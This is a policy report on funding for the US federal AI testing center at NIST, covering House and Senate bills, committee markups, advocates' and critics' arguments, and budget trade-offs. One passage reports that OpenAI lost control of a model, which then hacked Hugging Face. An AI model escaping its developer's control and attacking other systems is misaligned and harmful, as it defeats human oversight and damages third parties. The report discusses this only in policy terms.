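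Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, who led both Senate bills, had also signed the January 2024 letter requesting the center's first $10 million. Their first bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, would have written the AI Safety Institute into law under that name. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024. The Congressional Budget Office's *Legislation Ordered Reported by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2024) lists its effect on future appropriations as "Not estimated". The committee did not formally report the bill until December 18, about two weeks before that Congress ended and the bill expired. Any of the 2026 bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will also lapse.

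The senators' second attempt, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists 17 functions for the center, from cataloging AI tests to keeping a list of high-priority occupations, but authorizes no money for them. It would let NIST appoint up to 30 technical experts outside the usual federal pay rules, up from 15. Obernolte and Trahan's draft uses text from this bill, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and adds the $100 million.

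That $100 million would fund a center with much broader duties than today's. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, large AI developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and private auditors would check whether they complied. The center would license the auditors, review their findings and refer violations to the attorney general. The draft gives the center 27 duties in all, compared with seven under H.R. 9363, which would provide a fifth as much money per year.

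The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), so anyone who wanted the $100 million had to accept the override too. The override drew heavy criticism, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group. On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which they announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

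By December there were two rival proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The sums in the table do not allow for this work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, argued about a similar framework that a required assessment is effective only if the center has the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model.

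### The June markup and the July hearing

In late June 2026, the House Science Committee took up its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would authorize $120 million over six years and rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The provision would expire five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year of authorized funding.

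Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. He withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts, for much the same reason. The committee then approved the bill unanimously.

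Nobody quoted from the markup defended $20 million as the right amount. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that he "fully" supported amendments to raise the authorization. But he told members not to undermine the bill's progress, presumably because a fivefold increase could lose the bill votes on the floor. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment.

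At a July 22 hearing, Obernolte told White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that the amount needed would be "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that the center could use more resources but did not endorse a figure, FedScoop reported. His support was still notable because the president had requested less money for NIST in his budget for the coming year.

### The case for more money

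Advocates argue that AI companies should not be the only judges of their own models. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations wrote to House appropriators that NIST was a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards and well placed to measure AI systems' capabilities and risks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that signed the letter, argues separately that lawmakers need this information to write sound AI policy.

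Private auditors could also provide independent judgment. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would leave most of the checking to licensed private auditors, whose number could grow without a larger federal staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this industry would have to start from scratch. It suggests that the government might do the job faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

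The day before the July hearing, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. Obernolte said this "underscores the urgency" of the center's mission. The incident shows that loss of control is a present danger, but it is less clear that a bigger budget alone would have helped. The center tests models under voluntary agreements, so a company can decline to submit a model, and it can also lose control of one before any outside test. The Obernolte and Trahan draft addresses loss of control more directly than H.R. 9363 because it would require developers to report an incident to the center within 15 days of discovering it, which H.R. 9363 would not.

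Kratsios emphasized that the center has to compete with private pay, but a larger budget would only partly help it do so. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Department pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, and a larger appropriation would not raise either limit. If each expert cost $400,000 a year, including benefits, all 15 would cost $6 million, which the center could cover from its current $10 million. To hire more people on those terms, the center would need a higher limit, as in the 2026 Senate bill, or no limit, as in the Obernolte and Trahan draft. More money would still pay for ordinary staff and the computing that tests require.

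Advocates also compare the center with Britain's AI Security Institute. One supporter of the 2026 Senate bill, which authorizes no money, said in a statement published by Senator Todd Young's office that the British institute has "10x more staff and 10x more funding". That ratio implies a British budget of about $100 million, the same as Obernolte's figure. But the comparison leaves out NIST's other AI work, and $100 million is less than twice the $55 million for all AI research and measurement at NIST. Which comparison is fairer depends on how much of that other work supports model testing, which the budget documents do not specify.

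Supporters also argue that good standards help American industry, because companies can sell AI systems more easily if buyers trust the tests. The 2026 coalition cites the wide adoption of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, as evidence that the agency can produce such standards. The argument had broader business support two years earlier. In April 2024, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and 87 other signatories asked Senate appropriators for the full $47.7 million increase that NIST had requested for AI. The signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Hugging Face and the American Civil Liberties Union. None of those six signed the 2026 letter, which asked for an increase without naming an amount.

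OpenAI has continued to ask for more federal funding on its own. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to urge Congress to expand AI testing at the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). The company wanted the department to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. On the same trip, Altman argued against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. The two positions are compatible, but they also serve OpenAI's interests, because taxpayers would pay for the tests and the company could release its models whatever the results.

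### The case against

Some of the doubts come from people who want to spend more. Obernolte said that nobody yet knew what the center needed, and $100 million is a round number with no published staffing plan to support it. NIST had been due to tell House committees by April 23 what it would need to evaluate Chinese models, but that was only part of the center's work. H.R. 9363 allows but does not require the Commerce Department to study the center's funding needs. Requiring the study would answer this objection better than proposing another round number. Still, uncertainty about the right amount is not evidence for $10 million, a figure that predates most of the center's current duties.

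Another objection is that AI companies should pay, since they profit from the models and benefit from the standards. Obernolte and Trahan partly accept this. Their draft would let the center charge fees to the licensed auditors and to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained one of the largest models. The fees could not exceed the center's costs, and the center could spend them without an appropriation from Congress. If five developers split $100 million evenly, each would pay $20 million, which is 4 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest ones.

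Fees fit a compulsory system better than a voluntary one, because companies can decline a voluntary test to avoid paying for it. H.R. 9363, which keeps testing voluntary, includes no fees. President Trump's call for "tremendous self-policing" implies that companies could do more of the checking themselves, which would cost taxpayers less but leave companies judging their own models.

Some conservatives fear that money for safety leads to regulation. Commerce Secretary Lutnick expressed a similar view when he renamed the center in 2025. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, raised a related concern in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (January 2026), warning that the government's capacity to evaluate AI was growing faster than the framework for governing it. But it proposed that Congress put coordination, reporting duties and funding authority into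 law, and an authorization bill could do much of that.

Supporters of H.R. 9363 reply that the bill denies the center any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gives the center to regulate that company's related activities. The reply is convincing for this bill, but less so for the Obernolte and Trahan draft, which combines the $100 million with audits and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or for the three proposals that would let the government block models. The expertise a voluntary center builds would also make a later regulator more practical, which people who want a regulator may consider an advantage.

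A larger budget would not guarantee that the public sees the center's findings. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House science adviser and the national cyber director in a June 30 letter to have the center resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish evaluations, and companies can veto the release of anything they provided, so a center with $100 million could legally publish none of its test results. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would at least require periodic public summaries of the audits, with redactions. The center can still use unpublished tests to help developers fix flaws and to warn security agencies.

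### What $100 million would displace

Appropriators have to deal with the objection of budget restraint every year. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee describes balancing law enforcement, national security, science and space exploration with "limited resources". Its bill totals $81.06 billion, and the committee notes that the 2030 census will need much more money as the date approaches.

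The Senate committee's summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST, so $100 million for the center would be about 9 percent of the agency's budget. It would be a larger share of the money for NIST's own research, which is about $725 million in the House bill after earmarks. If the center got $100 million of that, NIST would have about $625 million for its other research, a quarter less than the roughly $834 million it had in fiscal 2026. More than half of that drop would come from the House's general cut, and the rest from the center's growth. The affected work could include the measurement research that the center's own testers use. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 is only $10 million more than the center gets now, and that increase equals about 1.4 percent of the House's $725 million.

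Congress could avoid the displacement by adding new money. An extra $90 million is about one dollar in every 900 in the Senate bill, but the FBI, federal prisons and NASA would be competing for the same money. The Institute for Progress argues that closing the center's funding gap would cost no more than a single F-35A fighter jet. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the jet is funded through a different appropriations act, so canceling one would not by itself free money for NIST.

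The think tank also suggests reallocating NIST's existing funds, which would displace other research, or using the Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund. That fund is better suited to one-time purchases than to salaries. The think tank also proposes a NIST foundation to support recruitment and partnerships with industry.

A higher total for NIST might not reach the center or the laboratories either. When the House passed the fiscal 2026 bill, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the investment "plants a seed that will grow a forest", as MacKenzie reported in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. NIST's total rose that year, but funding for the agency's own research fell because of earmarks.

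The Trump administration is prepared to spend billions on AI for other purposes. On the day of the July hearing, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a pledge large enough to fund the center for 50 years at $100 million a year. The money is for using AI in science, so it would not pay for testing whether AI systems are safe. Lawmakers also questioned Kratsios about cuts to research funding, which he acknowledged would decline overall in 2027. A proposal to spend billions on AI safety would face the same objections about cuts unless Congress added the money to the science budget instead of taking it from other research.
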